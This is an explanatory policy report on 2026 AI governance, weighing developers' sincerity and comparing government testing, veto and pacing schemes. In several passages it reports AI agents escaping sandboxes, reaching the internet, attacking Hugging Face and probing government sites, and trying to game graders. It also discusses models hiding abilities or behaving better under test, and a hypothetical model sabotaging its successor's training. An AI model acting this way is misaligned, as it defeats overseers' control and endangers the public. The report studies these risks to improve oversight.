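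Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, makes a more personal criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public", and thinks his September proposals "all benefit Anthropic". The company was ahead in the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to list its shares on the stock market. Amodei wanted government to make every developer adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic had already adopted, which would impose new costs on its rivals but few on Anthropic.

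It is fair to hold the listing against Amodei, because it would raise money for more computing power and bring in shareholders who may resist a slowdown. Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases.

### A fixed cost with and without an exemption

Suppose risk assessments and audits cost each developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. This figure is invented because there seems to be no published estimate, and so are the revenues of the two smaller developers below. The large developer's revenue is close to that of OpenAI, which took in $6.7 billion in the three months to June 2026. The exemption covers developers with revenue below $500 million.

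| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $27 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Medium | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Small | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the small developer would have to spend half its revenue on compliance and would probably close, while the large one would barely notice the cost. Sacks is right about this. The exemption solves the small developer's problem but does nothing for the medium one, which pays about 45 times as large a share of its revenue as the large developer does. The medium developer is much closer to challenging the leader, so an exemption can protect startups and still help the largest companies against their most serious rivals. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce that advantage.

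Some safety costs also grow with the amount of work a developer does. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models during training and evaluation uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The same system would add roughly 20% to a small developer's much smaller computing bill for that activity. Rules that mostly require monitoring would therefore favour large companies less than rules that mostly require paperwork.

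The choice of threshold matters as much as the cost. If the law counts only computing power, a startup with $20 million in revenue could cross the threshold with a single model and face the full $10 million cost. More startups would cross it each year as computing gets cheaper. Congress could raise the threshold over time or exempt companies with low revenue, but small developers can build dangerous models too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and alter, leaving few guardrails. The hospital patients in the Kestrel example would be no safer if Kestrel's developer were small enough to be exempt.

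### Rules that would hurt the company proposing them

One way to judge whether a company's proposal is sincere or a bid for advantage is to ask how much the rule would burden that company. By this test, a proposal to require embedded evaluators is weak evidence of sincerity. Amodei says that Anthropic has already begun working with them, so a law requiring them would mainly place new burdens on other developers.

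His proposed speed limit would slow Anthropic more. It would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and Anthropic relies heavily on its models for research. Even so, a slowdown can help the leader. If Anthropic is three months ahead and every developer has to wait three months, Anthropic keeps its lead and its rivals lose time in which they might have caught up. If the wait applied only to the most capable models, rivals could close the gap while Anthropic waited, so asking for that rule would be much better evidence that the company is willing to give up some of its lead.

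Amodei's positions on lawsuits and state laws are harder to explain as a bid for advantage. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that simply complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Large companies would usually prefer the opposite on both points, since they are the richest targets for lawsuits and have to follow every state's rules. But Anthropic gives up nothing by taking these positions until Congress acts on them.

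### Delays before any law required them

Accepting a cost before rivals do is usually better evidence of sincerity than supporting a law, though a company that cared only about profit might also accept one. Suppose a favourable law would be worth $3 billion to a company and a delay would cost it $1 billion. The delay would be profitable if it raised the law's chance of passing by more than about 33 percentage points. A delay is good evidence of sincerity only if it costs more than the company could expect to gain from looking responsible.

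OpenAI announced the first of these pauses in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some of the paused training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run remained on hold.

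On 20 September, an OpenAI agent found a gap in its sandbox's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its latest generation of models, and their use with software tools, although it considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

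The pause is some evidence of sincerity. OpenAI was in a poor position to accept a delay, because its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. But it also had selfish reasons to stop, since any company would want to avoid the lawsuits and bad publicity from another break-in. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second pause in three months, and The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) places it amid mounting reports of rogue agents. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong, but the shared limits it has requested would require more than that.

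Anthropic's summer pause was similar. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Reassigning staff is harder to fake than a pause because so many people know about it.

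Anthropic's six-week delay is more interesting because the company says no incident prompted it. Amodei announced it on 30 November in the essay that set out his plan for a law (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The stated purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei also said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models.

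He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead.

It is unclear how much Anthropic lost from the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would use its computers for the later stages of their training, in which case it would have lost little. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. People raised a similar doubt about OpenAI in August, suggesting that developers might start blaming safety for training runs that were going badly. Embedded evaluators could largely settle the question by checking what the computers were doing during the delay. Without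 the old release dates, the new schedule is even harder to assess.

### Conduct that points the other way

Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies as an advocate for AI safety, has listed nine things Anthropic has done that fit badly with its warnings (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). They include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revision of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

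Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and that the policy needed flexibility. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological misuse, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and delaying the release of Mythos. The Next Web, however, includes Anthropic's withholding of its most powerful model in a timeline of contradictions, because the company later released it.

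The computing deals are consistent with what Amodei has said all along, that Anthropic will keep building while it asks for rules that bind everyone. A critic can reasonably dislike that strategy, but it is not hypocrisy. The deals do make the six-week delay look small, though, because a company that buys this much computing power is planning to go much faster later.

The clearest problems appear when one compares Anthropic's public statements with what it told Congress. After its models had broken into other organisations' systems, it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that letter. The draft bill that Sacks attacked would have displaced significant parts of state law, but about six weeks later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further.

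Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft by saying that it translated the company's published framework into a bill and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so the draft revealed what Anthropic was prepared to accept. Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing. Amodei has since conceded that the letter and the draft "could have been handled better", and his November position on state law is an improvement, though it came only after the draft leaked.

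OpenAI's lobbying has also not always matched its public statements. It opposed California's AI safety bill the year after it asked for AI developers to be licensed.

### What the tests cannot settle

Most lobbying happens in private. The public knows about Anthropic's draft bill because someone leaked it to the press, and a company whose record looks more consistent may just have had fewer leaks. People within a company also want different things, so a softer bill from its lobbyists doesn't prove that its chief executive was pretending.

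The tests also don't show whether a company is right about the danger. A developer could give up a year's profit out of sincere fear of a risk that turned out to be small. And the tests would miss the kind of bias Karpf describes, in which the person proposing the rules is entirely sincere. Amodei has spent years building Anthropic's safety practices and presumably thinks they are good, so it is natural for him to recommend them to everyone else. He could pass every test of sincerity and still propose a law that suits Anthropic better than it suits the public.

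## How would government test AI models and block unsafe releases?

Today the US government tests a frontier model only if the developer agrees, and a bad result does not stop the release. The largest developers have proposed changes, and they disagree most about who should make the final decision. Anthropic would let government withdraw a dangerous model from the market, probably through a court. OpenAI would have government test and advise, and Google would give most of the work to an industry-funded body. All of these schemes depend on tests that are much less reliable than those for aeroplanes.

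### What CAISI does now

CAISI, the government's testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through agreements with individual developers. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

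Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write attack code in an ordinary test may write it readily without those safeguards, and a criminal who got past them could use the same abilities. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

The agreements give CAISI no authority over releases, and a developer can stop cooperating, as Britain's experience shows. Anthropic has said it submits its systems to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute before release, but in September Kelly reported that the company had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time in a month.

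The public also learns less from CAISI than it used to. Officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to an account relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. By November its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some work with outsiders still appears. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of test problems that helps agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a partnership with the centre (which it calls CAISSI).

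### The executive order of June 2026

The federal testing framework comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

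The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get the model. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, officials could have it from 30 January.

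The order does not give the government power to block a model's release. Its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no consequence for a model that does badly in testing. The section covers only hacking, so it does not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological virus. It does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs, only a consulting role.

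Developers can still face restrictions. The order limits only what its own section authorises, and Congress could still create a licence. Officials have also intervened by other means. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the federal government restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice in the summer of 2026, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios calls this "improvised regulation". It gives developers no published standard to meet, which is a good argument for a statute even for people who dislike regulation.

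### Anthropic's plan: an evaluator, an agency and a court

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June alongside Amodei's essay. Axios wrote at the time that the company's ideas went "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington".

The duties would apply to a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would have to test its models for the four dangers in Amodei's essay: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. It would have to publish a system card summarising the tests and their results whenever it released a markedly more capable model. It would also have to publish a report on the overall risk from its models at least every six months.

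An independent evaluator would then read the unredacted risk report, try out the most capable models and question the developer. The evaluator would publish a review and state any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The developer could generally not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

A government agency would read all of this and look for any of four violations:

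- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not qualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic gives no numerical threshold for "significant", so two competent evaluators could disagree about the same results, and the case against a model might depend on which one the developer hired.

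Anthropic suggests several ways lawmakers could restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue for a court to impose a penalty, with temporary orders for emergencies. Developers could challenge a penalty through a fast court review, and the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike. Lawmakers could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

That last restraint would change the scheme a great deal. If government hackers got a model to break into a power company but the evaluator had judged the model safe, the agency could act only by finding fault with the evaluator or the paperwork, so a private firm would in effect decide whether the model was safe to release. Anthropic proposes the restraint to prevent political abuse, which is a reasonable fear, but it would also keep government from using information that only it has.

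The framework also resembles aviation regulation less than Amodei's essay suggests. Amodei compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Anthropic's framework doesn't require anyone to approve a model before it goes on sale. The system card comes out with the model, and the evaluator reviews a report that may be months old. As written, the framework gives government a better chance of reversing a bad release than of preventing one. Congress could fix this by requiring the evaluator's review before release.

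### OpenAI's plan: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the same day as the executive order, proposes making CAISI a permanent body with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

CAISI would examine a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and then recommend improvements. Its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. The plan has no appeal procedure and has little need for one, because a developer that disagrees with CAISI could still release the model.

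A law would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the plan, Khan (2026) reviews the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan concludes that an evaluator without a veto is in practice "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Khan thinks public disclosure and the threat of lawsuits are workable for most of the framework. They are weakest for catastrophes, which a later lawsuit cannot undo.

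Khan's criticism of the deadline is harder to answer. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work, because a model could ship if CAISI didn't finish its review in time. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. Some deadline is still necessary, because without one a slow agency could block a model by never finishing its review. But the clock should stop while CAISI waits for the developer to answer questions, or the developer could stall until the deadline passed.

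The plan also depends on measurements that do not exist. OpenAI's highest priority is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure RSI, so CAISI would develop one with the companies it measures. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", Khan writes. Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

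OpenAI also wants CAISI to certify private firms that would assess developers periodically. Khan asks why government should not do this itself. Certifying private assessors makes sense when officials have too much work, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on developers for their fees, and they would be closer to the classified information that OpenAI cites as a reason to involve government. Khan's alternative seems better for now, if CAISI can hire the staff.

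### Google's plan: a certifying body that the industry pays for

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Developers would fund it, and its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. A federal agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it. Google argues that a FARO could pay market salaries and keep up with the technology better than a traditional agency.

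A developer would become a member after training a model with 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. FARO or NIST would soon replace that number with a test of what models can do. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and had tested the model appropriately. An audit firm would check each year whether the developer was following that framework. The developer could correct problems before the firm finished its report, which would go to FARO confidentially.

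At first, developers would write the standards for their own audits, so a developer with a lax framework could pass by following it. Google proposes that FARO adopt common standards later and that auditors could then test the models directly. Its paper gives no date for these changes and includes no penalty for a false attestation and no procedure for appeals.

It is also unclear how compulsory the plan would be. Google compares FARO to organisations that enforce "binding rules on their members", but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), which introduced the plan for Google, refers to "independent, voluntary audits". In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a related proposal for a standards body. According to Axios, it would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model.

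Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The objection has some force even for serious accidents, because FARO's test would be whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that wiped out hospital records by mistake, as Kestrel did in the hypothetical accident described earlier, might never meet that test.

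### Microsoft's licences and Meta's early access

Microsoft published the strictest of the five companies' plans in 2023. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes its proposal for a new regulator that would license both models before deployment and the data centres that train them. Developers would give notice of large training runs, and licensing would include outside testing. Operators of vital services would have "safety brakes" to disengage a system that misbehaved.

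Under Anthropic's plan, a developer can sell its model until an agency acts against it. Microsoft's plan would require a licence, so the developer could not sell the model until the regulator agreed, and a slow regulator would delay the release. Requiring approval first is safer when a model is dangerous, but it needlessly delays a model that is not.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes any review before release. He argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". He proposes that companies instead give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training.

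His offer would help officials by letting them see a model well before its release, so they could start preparing defences. But a partly trained model is a poor guide to the finished one, since later training and better software tools add abilities. Pielemeier and colleagues also find no mention of external audits in Meta's plan. Officials would have no new power to act on what they learned.

| Plan | Moves to government | Moves to private outsiders | Stays with the developer |
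|---|---|---|---|
| White House order (in force) | Testing for hacking ability, if the developer agrees | Early use by trusted partners | Whether to take part; whether to release |
| Anthropic | Seeking fines, bans and limits on use | Judging the risk | First tests; releasing until the agency acts |
| OpenAI | Testing before release; recommending changes | Yearly audits; periodic assessments | Whether to release |
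| Google | Supervising FARO | Setting standards; auditing | Attesting to its own compliance; whether to release |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licensing models and data centres | Possibly some of the testing | Building the model and applying for a licence |
| Meta | An early look at unfinished models | Nothing | Final testing; whether to release |

Only Anthropic's and Microsoft's plans would give government part of the release decision. Under Anthropic's and Google's plans, private bodies would do most of the checking, so the term "government oversight" overstates government's role in both.

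### One borderline model under three schemes

Suppose Kestrel is new and large enough that all three detailed schemes cover it. It is good at breaking into computer networks, but in the developer's own tests its filters block 99 out of 100 attempts to get help with attacks. An outside tester spends a week on Kestrel and gets around the filters by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps. The tester thinks a moderately skilled criminal could use this method to shut down a small water company. The developer thinks criminals would find it too much trouble.

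Under Anthropic's scheme, the developer publishes a system card and puts Kestrel on sale. Some weeks later, the evaluator reports that the risk is significant, which counts as a violation. In the version of the scheme that uses a court, the agency then sues. Kestrel stays on sale during the case unless the agency can show that a catastrophe is imminent. If the agency wins, the most likely penalties are a fine and a ban on the developer's next model until the developer repairs the filters. The threat of these penalties might well persuade the developer to repair the filters at once.

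Under OpenAI's scheme, CAISI finds the flaw before release and recommends a fix. The developer can refuse and start selling Kestrel if it publishes the finding and its reasons, which journalists and customers would read. Federal agencies could apparently still use Kestrel, because the scheme would bar them only from systems without a recognised evaluation, and Kestrel has had one. If CAISI ran out of time before finding the flaw, the public would get Kestrel without the warning.

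Google's scheme would not require any outsider to test Kestrel in the early years. The developer's framework requires filters that stop 95% of attempts, so the developer can truthfully attest that it complied. Months later, an auditor confirms this in a confidential report. Government testers might find the flaw through the executive order's voluntary arrangement, but they could not stop the sale.

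The same flaw therefore leads to a lawsuit, a public warning or a clean audit, depending on the scheme. The schemes rank differently if the tester is wrong about the danger. OpenAI's lets the developer ignore a mistaken finding, whereas Anthropic's could force it into months of litigation or make it worsen a useful product, so how much power a test should have depends on how often it is right.

### How far the comparisons with aviation and finance hold

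American rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers can measure whether a wing meets this standard, and the next wing from the same factory will behave in nearly the same way. Regulators also have records from millions of flights that show how often parts fail.

Regulators have nothing comparable for frontier models. A test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. If they missed a clever prompt or a useful software tool, a customer may later discover an ability the test didn't reveal. Removing the safeguards, as developers do for CAISI, helps testers see more, but they still can't tell when they have looked enough. People also deliberately search for weak points in a model's safeguards, a problem that doesn't arise when testing whether a wing can withstand a storm.

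A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to work out how the grading program would score them.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. A rule that blocks every model that fails the test would stop 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, and would let 10 dangerous models through.

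- Of the 50 dangerous models, 40 fail and 10 pass.
- Of the 950 safe models, 95 fail and 855 pass.
- A model that passes has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% before the test.
- Of the 135 models that fail, 95 are safe, or about 70%.

The veto would stop 40 dangerous models and hold back 95 safe ones, so most of the models it blocked would be harmless. It is still worth having if releasing one dangerous model does more harm than holding back about 2.4 safe ones (95 ÷ 40), which is surely true when the danger is a mass-casualty attack. False alarms are a much stronger argument against a veto when the possible harm is minor.

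Missed dangers are harder to deal with. If models learned to hide their abilities and the test caught only 40% of the 50 dangerous ones, 30 would pass. The chance that a model with a pass is dangerous would rise to about 3.4% (30 in 885), but its certificate wouldn't show the higher risk. Aviation regulators can use accident records to check how good their tests are. Nobody can yet do this for catastrophic AI risks, because the records would have to come from actual catastrophes.

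Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a company to check its own product. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft around the world, which is the kind of reversal Amodei has in mind. Government can reverse a model's release this way only if the model runs on computers under the developer's control. Once people have downloaded the weights, there is no way to recover every copy.

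The comparison with finance is weaker. Google cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as a model for FARO. It is a private body, overseen by a federal agency, that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. No single firm dominates it, whereas FARO would have about five members, each paying a large part of its budget. Examiners can also check brokers' trading records against settled rules, but FARO would start without common rules. Google also cites the American Medical Association, but doctors are licensed by state boards, not by the association.

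### Delay

Zuckerberg objects that waiting could lose America its lead, but a test before release adds a fixed delay and need not slow development. If a developer finishes a model every three months and holds each one for a month of testing, customers still get a new model every three months, each a month later than it would have been without testing. Meanwhile, the developer's researchers can use the finished model to build the next one. The lead in products on sale therefore shrinks by one month in total, however many models the developer releases.

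That would still matter if the lead were only a few weeks, or if every small update needed a new test. OpenAI therefore wants clear rules on which updates need another evaluation. Delay also keeps a model from people who would use it for defence, such as hospitals looking for security flaws in their own networks. Early access for trusted partners, as in the executive order, is a sensible answer, although it helps only those that officials and developers choose.

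### Secrecy

As of 10 September, the White House had not released its voluntary testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project's records request produced 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that they revealed very little.

Government has reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and questions about hacking may contain working attacks. Neither concern justifies hiding the testing rules, such as how long a test lasts or what happens after a bad result.

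Under the executive order, the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

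The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This reform would be useful and take little work. A company with early access to a powerful hacking model can repair its systems before its competitors do, so a secret selection process makes favouritism more likely.

### False assurance

When a model passes a test, people can become less careful than they should be, and this danger is greater when the developer chose the tester. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run or on outside assessors they select.

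Anthropic's framework has some remedies for this. Government could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. But Anthropic presents both measures as optional. Lawmakers could include the fund as an additional safeguard, and agencies could assign evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Any law that relies on private evaluators should include both measures, because without them a developer could look for the least demanding evaluator.

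Publishing what a test did not cover would also help. "CAISI spent three weeks on hacking and did not test for biological weapons" is much less likely to mislead a hospital than "CAISI tested this model". Outside tests are imperfect, but the alternative is usually the developer's word, which is no more reliable.

### Models that stay inside the company

A pre-release test doesn't cover a model that its developer never releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, and a company can use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it.

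The companies' plans only partly cover this. Under OpenAI's, certified assessors would periodically examine highly capable models in internal use and report to CAISI. Anthropic's would make developers include an internal model in the six-monthly risk report if it is substantially riskier than the models on sale. Google's attestation would come only before a release. All of these checks would be too slow to catch an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

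The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. OpenAI's plan covers incidents "involving deployed models", so an attack by a model in testing might not count. Anthropic's definition covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. The definition's other parts on catastrophic harm and on models that deceive their developers might not have covered the attack either. Both companies wrote their plans in June, a month before the attack. Lawmakers who borrow from the plans should widen these definitions.

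With better definitions, reports would arrive sooner, but still only after something had gone wrong. To catch a dangerous model during development, government would need either some control over training, such as the data centre licences Microsoft has proposed, or evaluators embedded in AI companies.

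## How could companies and government limit the pace of AI development?

A law could make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one, cap their models' capabilities, or limit the computing power used to improve them. Amodei wants a waiting period, and OpenAI's leaders want capability limits. A waiting period is the simplest to write into law, but on its own it would probably slow development by months rather than years. Any of these limits would require outsiders to check compliance from within the companies. If companies agreed to slow down without government involvement, they could break American antitrust law.

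### Why a check at release comes too late

Suppose Kestrel's developer finishes a successor, Kestrel 2, in January and plans to sell it in June. Thousands of copies immediately start writing code, running experiments and preparing training data for Kestrel 3. If Kestrel 2 has a hidden tendency to cheat, it could introduce flaws into that data, or into the software meant to contain Kestrel 3. An inspector who examines Kestrel 2 in May might discover the tendency, but Kestrel 3 would already be half built.

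The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposes letting a developer use a model to build its successor only after the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. He argues that using a model this way is more dangerous than selling it. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training. He also expects companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer, because a release requires filters, legal work and product design that research does not, and because the leading company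 may gain more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling its current models.

Patel's argument is convincing for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself, but weaker for misuse. A company can vet its own engineers but not millions of customers, so a model that is too dangerous to sell may still be safe enough for staff to use. His rule would also put pressure on a company to release such a model so that it could continue its research.

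### The employees' letter and Amodei's five principles

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, makes the smallest request, which is for help developing the tools for a slowdown rather than for the slowdown itself. Such tools would have to include ways to measure how fast AI is improving and to check a rival's claim to have slowed down. Developing them early makes sense because a government that decided to slow AI in an emergency would have no time to invent them.

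In September, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. His November essay turned the parts that Congress could enact into five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

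1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models. Government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders get "roughly employee-like access" to each developer's safety practices and risk controls.
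4. **A speed limit.** Developers do not let AI improve itself without human involvement. One way to prevent this is a wait before a much more capable model can help build later ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first two principles go well beyond the framework that Anthropic published in June, under which government would act mostly after a model is released. These principles would have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while still in testing. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

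The fourth principle would limit only the speed of AI self-improvement, so it would not apply if a human researcher found a much better way to train models. The fifth is more ambitious because it would limit the industry's overall pace, whatever the source of progress. It would also be much harder to write into law, since officials would need a measure of capability and a permitted rate of increase.

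### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Patel says this could later become much longer. During the wait, a developer can continue research using its older models, so the delay to the next model is shorter than the wait.

Suppose engineers would need six months to build Kestrel 3 using the original Kestrel, and Kestrel 2 makes them 50% faster. If they can use Kestrel 2 immediately, they finish in 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 months. If they have to wait two months, they do two months of the work with the original Kestrel. The remaining work would have taken four more months, but with Kestrel 2 it takes 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 months. They finish after about 4.7 months, so the two-month wait delays Kestrel 3 by only about 20 days. If Kestrel 2 made them three times as fast, the same wait would delay it by about 40 days. The wait therefore has more effect as models get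 better at research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow development.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the total effect of a waiting period using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he hopes pacing could provide.

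The exact number of days is unreliable because the calculation simulates events that have never happened. But it makes sense that the effect is small, since the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei could reply that the wait is one of five measures and can be lengthened. A longer wait would help, but a developer could get around it by releasing many small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, a law would have to count their combined improvement.

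Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which Amodei calls a first small step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. In that case, the waits would delay development by only 84 days in total, even if all research stopped during each one.

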